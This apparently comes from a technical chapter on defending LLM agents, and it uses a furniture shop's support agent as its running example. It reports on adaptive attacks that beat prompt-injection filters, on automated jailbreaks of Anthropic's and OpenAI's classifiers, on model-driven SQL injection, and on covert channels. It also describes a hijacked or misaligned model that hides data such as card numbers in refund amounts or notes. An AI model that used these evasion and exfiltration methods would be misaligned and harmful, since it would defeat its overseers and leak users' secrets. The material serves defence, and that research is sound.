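The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally accept, and that the attacker's prompt can blend in with many possible innocent ones. Ball and colleagues prove only that *some* model defeats every fast filter. They construct one that searches each prompt for a hidden puzzle, and they admit that this behaviour may be contrived. The result therefore rules out a fast filter that would make every model safe, but it doesn't show that a particular filter fails to protect the shop's agent, which doesn't search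 complaints about lamps for puzzles. In practice, a model that reasons for several minutes or runs code can still extract things from a message that a quick filter has no time to find.

Ball and colleagues' other theorems fit a misaligned model better than an outside attacker. If the model and a malicious user share a secret key, a filter fails even if it has more computing power than the model, as long as the filter can't break standard cryptography. A similar result applies to output filters if the harm becomes apparent only when somebody acts on the output. Their example is a cost-cutting plan that subtly steers a company away from certain customers. The problem remains even if the filter can rewrite prompts instead of just blocking them.

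Ball and colleagues add that a filter as capable as the model would make the model pointless, because the company could use the filter instead. This makes sense if the company distrusts the model. If the company is worried about outside attackers, a second copy of the same model can still be a useful filter, because an attacker has to write text that fools both copies.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

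How well filters perform in practice depends heavily on who tests them. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

They used four kinds of attacker:

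- an algorithm that uses the model's internal calculations to improve the attack
- a language model that learns by reinforcement which attacks work
- a search program in which a language model revises earlier attempts
- people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes

For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed.

Four of the twelve defences were filters. The researchers tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while attackers plant text in its tool results to divert it. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attack worked. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard one, and the search program could make up to 800 queries per scenario. All columns except the last show results for agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

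| Filter | Legitimate tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search attack | Search attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |

PIGuard gave the most protection, but with it the Gemini agent completed only about half as many legitimate tasks. PromptGuard hardly reduced the agent's usefulness and hardly stopped the search attack. On GPT-5 Mini the fixed attack never worked, with or without a filter, so a developer who tried only that attack would have judged every filter perfect. (The rate for Protect AI on GPT-5 Mini is higher than the rate with no filter. The researchers left out tasks that this filter made impossible, so the two rates don't cover quite the same scenarios.)

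The other defences did no better. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search program raised it to 96%. The learning attacker beat StruQ in every case the researchers tried. Data Sentinel, which checks whether untrusted text stops a model from repeating a hidden test phrase, had a reported miss rate near zero, but the learning attacker bypassed it every time. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless dummy task and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search program succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% with a full description of it.

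People did even better than the search program. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each. The best individual who tried them all succeeded in 75%. Human success rates per submission were much lower, at 2.4% or less against MELON, depending on the model. This is because the per-submission rate divides successes by all attempts, including those of beginners, while the program's rate counts a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 attempts works.

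Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the defences, because they had to test different defences on different benchmarks. They also deliberately gave the attackers large computing budgets. Against the four filters, the search program received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Somebody who emails the furniture shop would probably get neither, though the agent's reply might reveal the verdict. Three of the four filters were small classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and the study did not include Anthropic's much larger ones. It also left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before reading untrusted text, because most of the benchmark's attacks could not succeed against them.

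### Repeated attempts and rare attacks

Even a good filter gets worse with repetition. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. A filter that always gives the same answer to the same email will block a rejected email all 500 times the attacker sends it. Some cases may resist almost every attempt, as Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggested. But an attacker who adapts does better than the formula predicts, because each failure reveals something about what to try next. A wording that has worked once will probably work again, so reusing it has more than a 1% chance of success.

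Independence also matters when combining filters. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated, but filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, two ordinary classifiers agreed with each other more closely than a classifier and a probe did. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

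False alarms are a separate problem, and they get worse as attacks become rarer. Suppose that 10 of a million messages are attacks, and that the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

0.005 × 999,990 ≈ 5,000 false alarms.

Even if the filter also catches all ten attacks, only about one alarm in 500 is real. Staff who check the alarms by hand will soon expect every one to be false. If the filter blocks flagged messages automatically, 5,000 honest messages go unanswered. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% still leaves about 500 false alarms, or 50 for every attack.

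These mistakes also cluster among certain users. Someone who writes in an unusual dialect, or whose job is to investigate fraud, may trigger the filter again and again while most customers never notice it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest published results for filters come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes thousands of example questions and answers, covering both permitted and forbidden content. Software then translates and rewords the examples and wraps some in known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples, so it can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples.

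The original output classifier scores the answer after each token and stops it if the score passes the threshold, so users can start reading before the model finishes. The classifiers also run separately from the model. According to Anthropic, as reported by SecurityWeek, this means that getting past the model's refusals doesn't switch them off.

Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to attack an early version of its text filters. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a subject. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

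One reported attack seemed to succeed, but the classifier had correctly flagged the answer. The fault was in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Filtering therefore also depends on the software stopping the output in time.

This early version also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

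Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs that paid testers attacked. They call an attack high-risk if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the original design | High-risk attacks found | Real queries refused |
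|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that refers suspicious cases to a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe that refers suspicious cases to a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe checks all traffic and passes only about 5.5% of it to the more compute-intensive classifier, which greatly reduces the total compute needed. The system refused only one query in 2,000, and some of those queries were presumably harmful.

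The improvement in security is less certain, because testers found so few successful attacks. At the original design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts. If successes were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the reward structure between some of the tests. The bounty programme doesn't include every capable attacker, and experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

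The focus on universal jailbreaks also leaves out damage from narrower ones. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of what Anthropic described as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026).

Low refusal rates are also harder to achieve in other subjects. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, but both security staff and criminals look for software flaws every day. Anthropic says it deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many harmless requests along with the dangerous ones. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger than for earlier models. Another set of Fable 5's safeguards, which restricted help with developing advanced AI models, was at first invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised, made these safeguards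 visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### What a higher cost to attackers is worth

In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for these classifiers. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, people had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the system and found only one universal jailbreak that fully succeeded. The automated attack's only feedback was whether the filter had blocked each attempt. It used about 660,000 queries and cost around $330. After the researchers also improved their prompts, the resulting answers contained on average 68% of the technical details the graders looked for. The attack also got past OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, at a cost of about $210.

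The classifiers still offer some protection, because $330 is only the cost of running the attack. Developing it took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary account that triggered so many alarms would probably have lost access long before the attack succeeded.

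A filter is therefore more useful if someone reviews what it blocks. It is hard to identify an attack from one suspicious message, but easy from thousands of similar ones sent by related accounts. AISI recommends monitoring across many messages because it expects that improving the classifiers alone may not be enough. Both companies have added measures against this attack.

Cost also determines who can attack. A filter that stops people who copy a jailbreak from a forum removes many attackers, even if a government laboratory can still get through. By this standard, the weaker filters that Nasr and colleagues tested achieved little. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search program typically needed 13 queries to succeed without a filter, 21 to 30 with three of the filters and 46 with PIGuard. (These medians leave out the scenarios in which it never succeeded.)

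The effort needed to get past a filter can also fall suddenly, because an attacker can copy a universal jailbreak in seconds even if it took months to find. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity accounts for this by scoring how easily someone can get hold of a jailbreak and how much work they need to turn it into a real attack, as well as what it allows them to do.

Jailbreaks have also become less damaging to the quality of a model's answers. Elaborate disguises used to make answers much worse because the model also had to decode them. Two attacks on the original Constitutional Classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32% respectively. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of a third of its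 normal score, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. AISI's attack lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 2%.

Those were multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary test on a longer task that required the model to act as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise companies not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe.

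The value of a filter to the furniture shop depends on what it protects. If getting past the filter cost a fraudster $330, nobody would do it for a single €80 refund, but somebody might do it for the whole customer database, or for a wording that also worked on every other shop using the same filter.

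## What a fixed output format guarantees

The furniture shop can also use constrained decoding to keep its agent's output in a fixed format. As the model writes, software blocks every next token that would break a given grammar.

Suppose the shop wants the agent to end each case with a JSON object that has three fields. The category must be "damaged", "missing", "late", "wrong item" or "other". The refund must be a whole number of euros from 0 to 100. The note to staff can contain any text. Programmers call such a description of fields and permitted values a schema. For the broken lamp, the agent might write:

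`{"category": "damaged", "refund": 80, "note": "Lamp arrived broken."}`

### Blocking tokens one at a time

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, describe an efficient way to enforce a format during this process. Before the model starts, software turns the format into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, like those used to recognise regular languages. It also lists, for each state, the tokens that can come next without breaking the format. While the model writes, the software sets the probability of every token not on the current state's list to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and picks a token. The automaton then moves to its next state, and the process repeats.

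Earlier software checked every token in the vocabulary at each step, which for GPT-2 meant 50,257 tokens. With the lists, the software only has to look up the current state. The shop's schema has no unlimited nesting, so states are enough. For formats with unlimited nesting, such as lists that can contain other lists, Willard and Louf add a stack.

At the start of the shop's JSON object, the automaton permits only tokens that spell out `{"category": "`, so that text is fixed. It then permits only the five categories. If the model gives "damaged" a probability of 60%, "missing" 20%, and words outside the list 20%, the software excludes those words and rescales the first two to 75% and 25%.

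The refund needs a few more states. If each digit is a separate token, they are:

| Refund so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any digit |
| 1 | Any digit, or the comma that ends the number |
| 2 to 9 | Any digit, or the comma |
| 10 | 0, or the comma |
| 0, 11 to 99, or 100 | The comma |

Suppose a hostile email has persuaded the model to refund €500. The model writes "5" and then "0", both of which the automaton permits. It gives another "0" a probability of 95%, but the automaton permits only the comma. The shop therefore refunds €50, an amount that nobody chose. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this kind of enforcement myopic because it blocks tokens that break the grammar now without considering what output the permitted ones will lead to.

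### What the guarantee covers

Unlike any filter in the previous section, constrained decoding guarantees that every completed output fits the required format. The agent cannot refund €500, invent a sixth category or add a field for a different bank account. This holds whatever the model has read or is trying to do, so it applies equally to an outside attacker and a misaligned model.

The guarantee holds only if the enforcement software has no errors and the model finishes its output. If the output reaches a length limit halfway through the note, the shop receives an incomplete object. So the receiving program still has to check what it gets.

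Asking a model for JSON in the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will return valid JSON. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models and found that 55.7% of their outputs had a valid format when the prompt only asked for it, compared with 92.2% when the format was enforced. Length limits may account for some of the remaining failures. Some products also enforce less than a developer might assume. OpenAI's JSON mode, for example, ensures that the output is JSON but not that it has the right fields.

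A strict check after the model responds protects the payment software as well as constrained decoding does, because it rejects all malformed output, though the shop has to query the model again after each rejection. A loose check is dangerous because it might accept an object with no refund amount, and the result would then depend on how the next program handles the missing value.

### The effect on answer quality

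A required format can make a model's answers worse, though researchers disagree about why. Lee and colleagues compared free-form answers, answers in a requested format and answers in an enforced format. Across the open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the opposite on 200 school maths problems. Asking for JSON slightly improved the accuracy of two of three models, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The studies used different models, tasks and schemas, so neither shows how much enforcement lowers accuracy in general.

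One explanation for some of the variation, from Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), is that a format does little harm until the task pushes a model near its limits. On difficult maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON. GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with JSON, and the loss remained when its output limit was four times as long. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its long JSON answers hit the length limit. Even the stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

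Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in three newer closed models, including Haiku 4.5, when they only asked for a format. Fan found a much larger loss for Haiku 4.5, probably because the schema required a worked and verified solution inside the JSON.

Both studies recommend letting the model reason first and format its answer afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a separate formatting step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. In one of Fan's tests, forcing GPT-4o mini to answer through a tool call left it no room to reason and cut its score from 60% to 10%.

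The shop's task is easier than competition maths, so it would probably lose less. If the shop lets the model reason first, it should discard the reasoning before any other program or person reads it. Otherwise it has added a free-text channel to the output it was trying to restrict. Enforcing the format also takes time, though Verma measured a slowdown of only 5% to 27%.

### Well-formed answers that are wrong

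A manipulated model can still choose the wrong category or refund €100 for an €80 lamp. The category and refund together allow only 505 combinations, about nine bits of information, but the note can contain almost any text because the automaton permits almost any token until the closing quotation mark. The note could include another customer's address, or an instruction for the next person or model that reads it.

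Models also make mistakes without an attacker. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four open models as restaurant ordering agents, using a menu of seven dishes and 300 orders with known correct answers. With an enforced schema, every output was valid:

| Model | Valid outputs | Correct orders | Accepted orders it should have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
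| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

The last column is a share of all 300 cases. In one case, Qwen3 accepted an order from a customer who ruled out dairy and then asked for cheese sauce on the fries. It also accepted a burger with pineapple, which wasn't on the menu. A schema that listed the permitted additions for each dish could prevent the pineapple order, but it couldn't detect the dairy conflict unless it also accounted for what the customer had said.

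These are mostly small models, and Li counted an order as wrong if any detail was wrong, so current models would probably do much better. The schema did help the weaker models a little. Llama wrongly accepted 13.3% of orders when the prompt only asked for JSON, and 8.3% when the schema was enforced. For GPT-OSS, the difference in correct orders was too small to distinguish from chance.

Tool calls can also be valid but wrong. Verma found that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote valid calls every time without an enforced schema, and that enforcing one left their accuracy at about 55%. Mistral also called a tool in more than half of the cases where no tool was appropriate. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that models whose outputs matched the schema over 97% of the time still got 17% to 31% of the individual values wrong.

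Enforcement can also hide mistakes. Software can detect a malformed answer and ask again. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that hard schemas turned some errors into valid outputs with wrong answers, which retrying on a parsing error doesn't fix. A schema therefore needs a value that lets the model decline to decide. The shop's "other" category does this if the software sends those cases to a person and pays nothing in the meantime. Li also recommends checking every well-formed order against the restaurant's menu and safety rules, and rejecting any that fail.

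### When the output becomes an input

A model's output is another program's input, so it raises all the problems that LangSec studies. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) makes this argument about structured output and tool use. Developers add features to output parsers whenever customers want them, without considering how complex the language is becoming. The parsers usually are not isolated from the main application. An attacker who can influence the model's output can therefore use it to try to exploit the parser.

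With tool use, the output also selects which operations run and on what values. Von Hippel and Miyazono want software to enforce policies such as "the database tool never deletes anything". They found that at one company that routes requests to language models, about 21% of requests involved structured output and 33% involved tool calls.

Later flaws in parsers support the first part of their argument. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025), any logged-in user of a server running vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models, could run code on that server by getting the model to put the code in a tool call. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) explains that the parser for Qwen3-Coder models passed values to a Python function that runs text as code, but only when it didn't recognise their declared type. The tool call could be well-formed, so enforcing its outer format wouldn't have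 removed the flaw, but declaring a recognised type for every value would have avoided it.

GitLab (2025) reported in May that another vLLM parser searched for tool calls with a regular expression so complicated that an attacker could stall the service. In December, OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) described a critical flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications. LangChain uses a reserved key to mark its own objects when it saves them as text, but it failed to escape that key in other people's data. An attacker's data could therefore pass for a LangChain object when the program read it back, and the attacker could use this to extract secrets. Forged role markers exploit the same kind of mistake.

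The second part of the argument is harder to apply. Software can often check whether a database query would delete something, but it can't check from a refund request whether the customer is lying.

### Model-written SQL

A field in a well-formed output can itself contain a program. Many chatbots answer questions about a database by having a model write an SQL query, which other software then runs. Parameterised queries can't protect this design, because the model writes the structure of the query as well as the values. Requiring valid SQL doesn't help either, since a query that deletes every customer record is valid SQL.

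In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested LangChain chatbots whose database connection had full permissions. With the default prompt, GPT-3.5 deleted tables, changed records and revealed other users' details whenever a user asked. The researchers then told the model which queries were forbidden, but still got past these restrictions. They also planted text in a database record that made the chatbot run a harmful query when a different user asked an innocent question. They repeated each attack 30 times, and all but one succeeded every time. The exception, which altered the chatbot's answers, succeeded 60% of the time in one setup.

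Those models are old, but the design is still in use. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't need to write any SQL, because the model translates a plain-language request into it.

The most reliable defences restricted the queries rather than the model. Pedro and colleagues gave the chatbot a database account that could only read, so the database refused every query that would change something. To stop the chatbot from reading other people's records, they rewrote its queries before running them. If user 5 asks for everyone's email address, the model might write `SELECT email FROM users`. The software replaces the table with a smaller one that contains only that user's record:

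`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias`

Once the software has rewritten the model's query, the database returns only one address, even if the original query would have returned more. Rewriting took less than two milliseconds on average. But the software has to find every mention of a protected table, so it needs to parse the query exactly as the database does.

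Neither measure stopped the attack that altered the chatbot's answers. That attack used text the chatbot was allowed to read. The researchers could stop it only with a second model that looked for planted instructions, and they acknowledge that an attacker might fool that model too.

Von Hippel and Miyazono recommend making model-written queries conform to a safe, predefined sublanguage of SQL. A support agent needs only a very small sublanguage. The furniture shop could let the model supply only an order number, which the software would put into a parameterised query with the condition that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in. The agent could no longer answer unforeseen questions, such as which lamp breaks most often, but customers don't need it to.

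### Lists of permitted shell commands

Coding agents search files, run tests and install software by writing shell commands. Asking a person to approve each command is slow, so a developer may keep an allowlist of commands the agent can run without approval. An allowlist is in effect an output format in which the command's name must come from a fixed list, but the agent chooses the options and file names that follow it.

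The names on such a list can be misleading. People mostly use the Unix command `find` to list files, but its documented options can also delete those files or run another program on each of them. A developer who permits `find` therefore also permits deletion and every program that `find` can start. Test runners are even riskier because they execute the project's code, which the agent may have just written.

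An allowlist that checks only the first word of each line also misses a forbidden command after a semicolon. Running programs without a shell removes this problem, but the dangerous options remain.

Blocking those options one by one repeats the mistake of blocking bad SQL strings, and a new version of the program may add more dangerous ones. It is safer to list the permitted options too. For example, the developer could permit `find` only with a folder inside the project and a pattern for file names. These commands form a regular language, which a simple recogniser can check completely. No such list is enough for a test runner, because the danger is in the code it runs, so the developer has to limit what that code can reach.

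### A checked language for messages between agents

Agents also send messages to one another, usually in ordinary language or loosely defined JSON. O'Connor (2026), in *CBCL*, proposes a stricter alternative, which the author presented at LangSec's workshop in May. CBCL stands for Common Business Communication Language. Its messages use nested brackets and begin with a word that gives their purpose, as in this question to an agent called Alice:

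`(ask @alice "Status of task-42?")`

CBCL has eight basic message types, and agents can add their own. A group of shipping companies could define a "track shipment" message as a template that expands into a basic message. Agents can send each other these definitions while running, which is risky because a definition from an unknown agent changes what the receiving agent's software will accept.

Three rules limit the definitions:

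- A definition can't refer to itself, directly or through other definitions, so it can't expand forever.
- It has to declare limits on its size, nesting and checking time, and these can't exceed fixed maximums. For example, an expanded message can have at most 8,192 characters.
- It can't redefine any of the eight basic types.

CBCL messages stay within the deterministic context-free languages, for which equivalence is decidable. New definitions could break this, because combining two deterministic context-free languages doesn't always produce another one. CBCL avoids the problem by requiring every added message type to appear inside a wrapper that names the set of definitions it belongs to. The parser reads that name first and uses it to select which rules to apply.

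O'Connor proved these properties in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The 176 theorems show, among other things, that the parser always finishes, that it accepts exactly the messages in the grammar, and that adding new definitions under the rules keeps the language in its class. In separate tests, the software rejected or halted hostile definitions designed to expand without end or replace a basic message type. Checking a simple message took less than a millionth of a second.

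The proofs apply to a parser generated from the Lean code. The faster parser intended for practical use is a separate Rust program, which O'Connor tests against the proved parser but hasn't proved correct. The proofs also don't cover the tools an agent calls or what the agent does after accepting a message. CBCL supports signed definitions, but its users must decide whose signatures to trust. Its templates can't add up the lines of an invoice or check that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation, so other software has to do both.

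The proofs also don't cover the meaning of messages. The question to Alice contains a quoted string, which can hold any text, just like the note in the furniture shop's schema. If Alice is a language model, Alice can follow an order planted in that string. O'Connor argues correctly that an agent's parser never confuses instructions with data, because definitions and message content have different structures, but this doesn't prevent the model from confusing them.

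## How much can pass through a narrow output

An attacker who has taken over the furniture shop's agent can smuggle out a secret through any output the attacker can see. Suppose the planted instructions tell the agent to encode a stranger's card number in refund amounts. A refund of €53 means the next two digits are 5 and 3, so eight refunds convey all sixteen digits. Each refund fits the schema, and a filter can't detect that 53 is part of a card number. But the shop knows how many different outputs it allows, so it can calculate the most information that could leak this way.

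### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a person who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The user can tell from wrong results that the program has done its job badly, but there is usually no sign that it has leaked data.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. One group, storage channels, consists of places where the program can write and its owner can later read, such as a file. Some are easy to overlook. For example, many systems block a program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A confined program can therefore send a bit by opening a file for reading or leaving it closed, and the owner's program can receive the bit by trying to write to the same file.

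Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services, which the owner has to see. Restricting the form of the bill can cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but cutting it to zero takes much more drastic measures. The shop's refunds are a legitimate channel too.

Lampson defined a covert channel as one not meant for communication at all. For example, a program can switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's security criteria from the 1980s, uses the term more broadly, to include hidden storage routes.

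A program forbidden to call any other program would be confined, but it could do very little, because even a request to the operating system counts as a call. Under Lampson's more practical rule, masking, the user determines what the program sends through each legitimate or covert channel. For example, the user could work out the bill from a published price list, as companies do when they issue purchase orders. To mask the program's effect on the machine's speed, the operating system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity.

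The furniture shop can partly mask its refunds by paying either the full price in its own records or nothing. The agent then no longer chooses the amount, and each refund decision reveals at most one bit. The stolen card number would take about 50 decisions instead of eight. (The last digit of a card number is a check digit, so the agent only has to send fifteen.)

Masking every channel can take a lot of resources, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all the channels in even a moderately complex system. The less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit it.

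### Counting the possible messages

Suppose an agent sends one of k possible messages. Someone who sees the message learns which of the k it was and nothing more, so it can distinguish at most k different secrets. One yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and b such answers can distinguish 2ᵇ secrets. A choice among k messages therefore carries at most log₂ k bits. If the agent makes n choices in a row, there are kⁿ possible sequences, and the limit is

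log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k.

This limit holds for any code that the sender and receiver use, however ingenious, and nobody has to detect the hidden message.

For the support agent's schema, the limits are:

| Output | Possible messages | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Refund, in whole euros from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Category and refund together | 505 | 9.0 bits |
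| Note of 200 characters, using the 95 printable keyboard characters | 95²⁰⁰ | About 1,300 bits |
| Note of 200 characters, using any of 150,000 Unicode characters | 150,000²⁰⁰ | About 3,400 bits |

A 200-character note in normal English carries much less than 1,300 bits, because most strings of that length aren't English. A sensible-looking note can still be unsafe, since a model can choose its wording to carry a hidden message.

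A count of an agent's possible messages has to include everything the receiver can observe. If an agent that answers yes or no can also fail to answer, it has three possible messages and can send about 1.6 bits. If the receiver can also tell in which second of a minute the answer arrived, there are 2 × 60 + 1 = 121 possibilities, or about 6.9 bits. Software can remove both extra signals by releasing every answer at the end of the minute and sending "no" when there isn't one. An agent that can handle ten emails in any order can also send almost 22 bits to anyone who can see which of the 3,628,800 possible orders it chose.

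A limit in bits also limits how well an attacker can guess a secret. Let p be the attacker's best chance of guessing it in one try before seeing any output. With k possible outputs, the attacker has one best guess for each, and each guess had a chance of at most p of being right beforehand. The overall chance of success is therefore at most k × p. For a random four-digit PIN, seeing one category and refund can raise the chance of success from 0.01% to about 5%.

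Researchers have often measured leaks by an average rather than by counting possible messages. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) shows how this can mislead. Smith's example, applied to a random 256-bit key, compares two programs. One prints the whole key if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise prints the number 1. The other always prints the last 33 bits. On average, the first leaks about 32.2 bits and the second 33, so the first looks slightly safer. But the first reveals the entire key one time in eight, while the second always leaves 223 bits to guess. Counting messages avoids this mistake, because the first program has about 2²⁵³ possible outputs and so could leak up to about 253 bits. Smith considers only programs that always finish, so in practice the count also has to include the possibility of no output.

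### The size of the secret

Whether a limit protects a secret depends mostly on the secret's size. A 256-bit encryption key, which might unlock the shop's whole customer database, fits in 256 yes-or-no answers or 29 combinations of category and refund. A single 200-character note can hold five such keys.

The shop could try to spoil the signal by flipping some of the answers at random. If a share p of the answers is wrong, each one can still carry up to

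C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. With 10% of the answers flipped, C is 0.531, so the key needs about 256 ÷ 0.531 ≈ 482 answers at best. The sender uses the extra answers to correct the errors. With 40% flipped, the key needs about 8,800 answers, but by then honest answers are right only 60% of the time. Lampson had already pointed out that a suitable code gets information through a noisy channel reliably unless the program's effect on it is exactly zero.

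Official guidance once judged channels by their speed. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a rate above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. It considers less than one bit per second acceptable in most settings, because slowing such channels further can slow the system for legitimate users. It also says that, where possible, systems should be able to log the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

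A rate limit protects a very large file well, but it is a poor defence for something as short as a password or an address. At one bit per second, sending a 256-bit key takes a little over four minutes, while sending a terabyte takes about 250,000 years. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a similar distinction between systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information escapes and systems that fail only if information escapes at a high, continuous rate.

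### Slowing the theft of model weights

If a model's weights take up one terabyte and only one gigabyte a day can leave the data centre, copying them out takes 1,000 days.

Anthropic began limiting outgoing data in this way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards for that release. Anthropic intended them for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's filters. The more than 100 new security controls included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights.

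The large size of the weights then helps the defender. A thief must either copy them quickly, causing unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block, or copy them slowly and stay hidden for longer. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It also says that introducing the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which itself had security benefits. Later it may have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

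Theft is still possible under these limits. The 2025 safeguards weren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company, and an attacker who controls the equipment that enforces a limit can raise the limit. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, but a thief who compresses the weights needs less time to get them out. Shrinking the terabyte to a tenth of its size would cut the 1,000 days to 100.

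The limit must also leave room for replies to customers. One gigabyte a day is enough for about half a million replies of 2,000 characters each, far fewer than a popular chatbot sends. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) roughly halved the compressed size of chatbot text by adapting the language model that does the compressing to each topic, which would let about twice as many replies pass under the same limit. They warn that an attacker could use the same methods to get more information out per bit.

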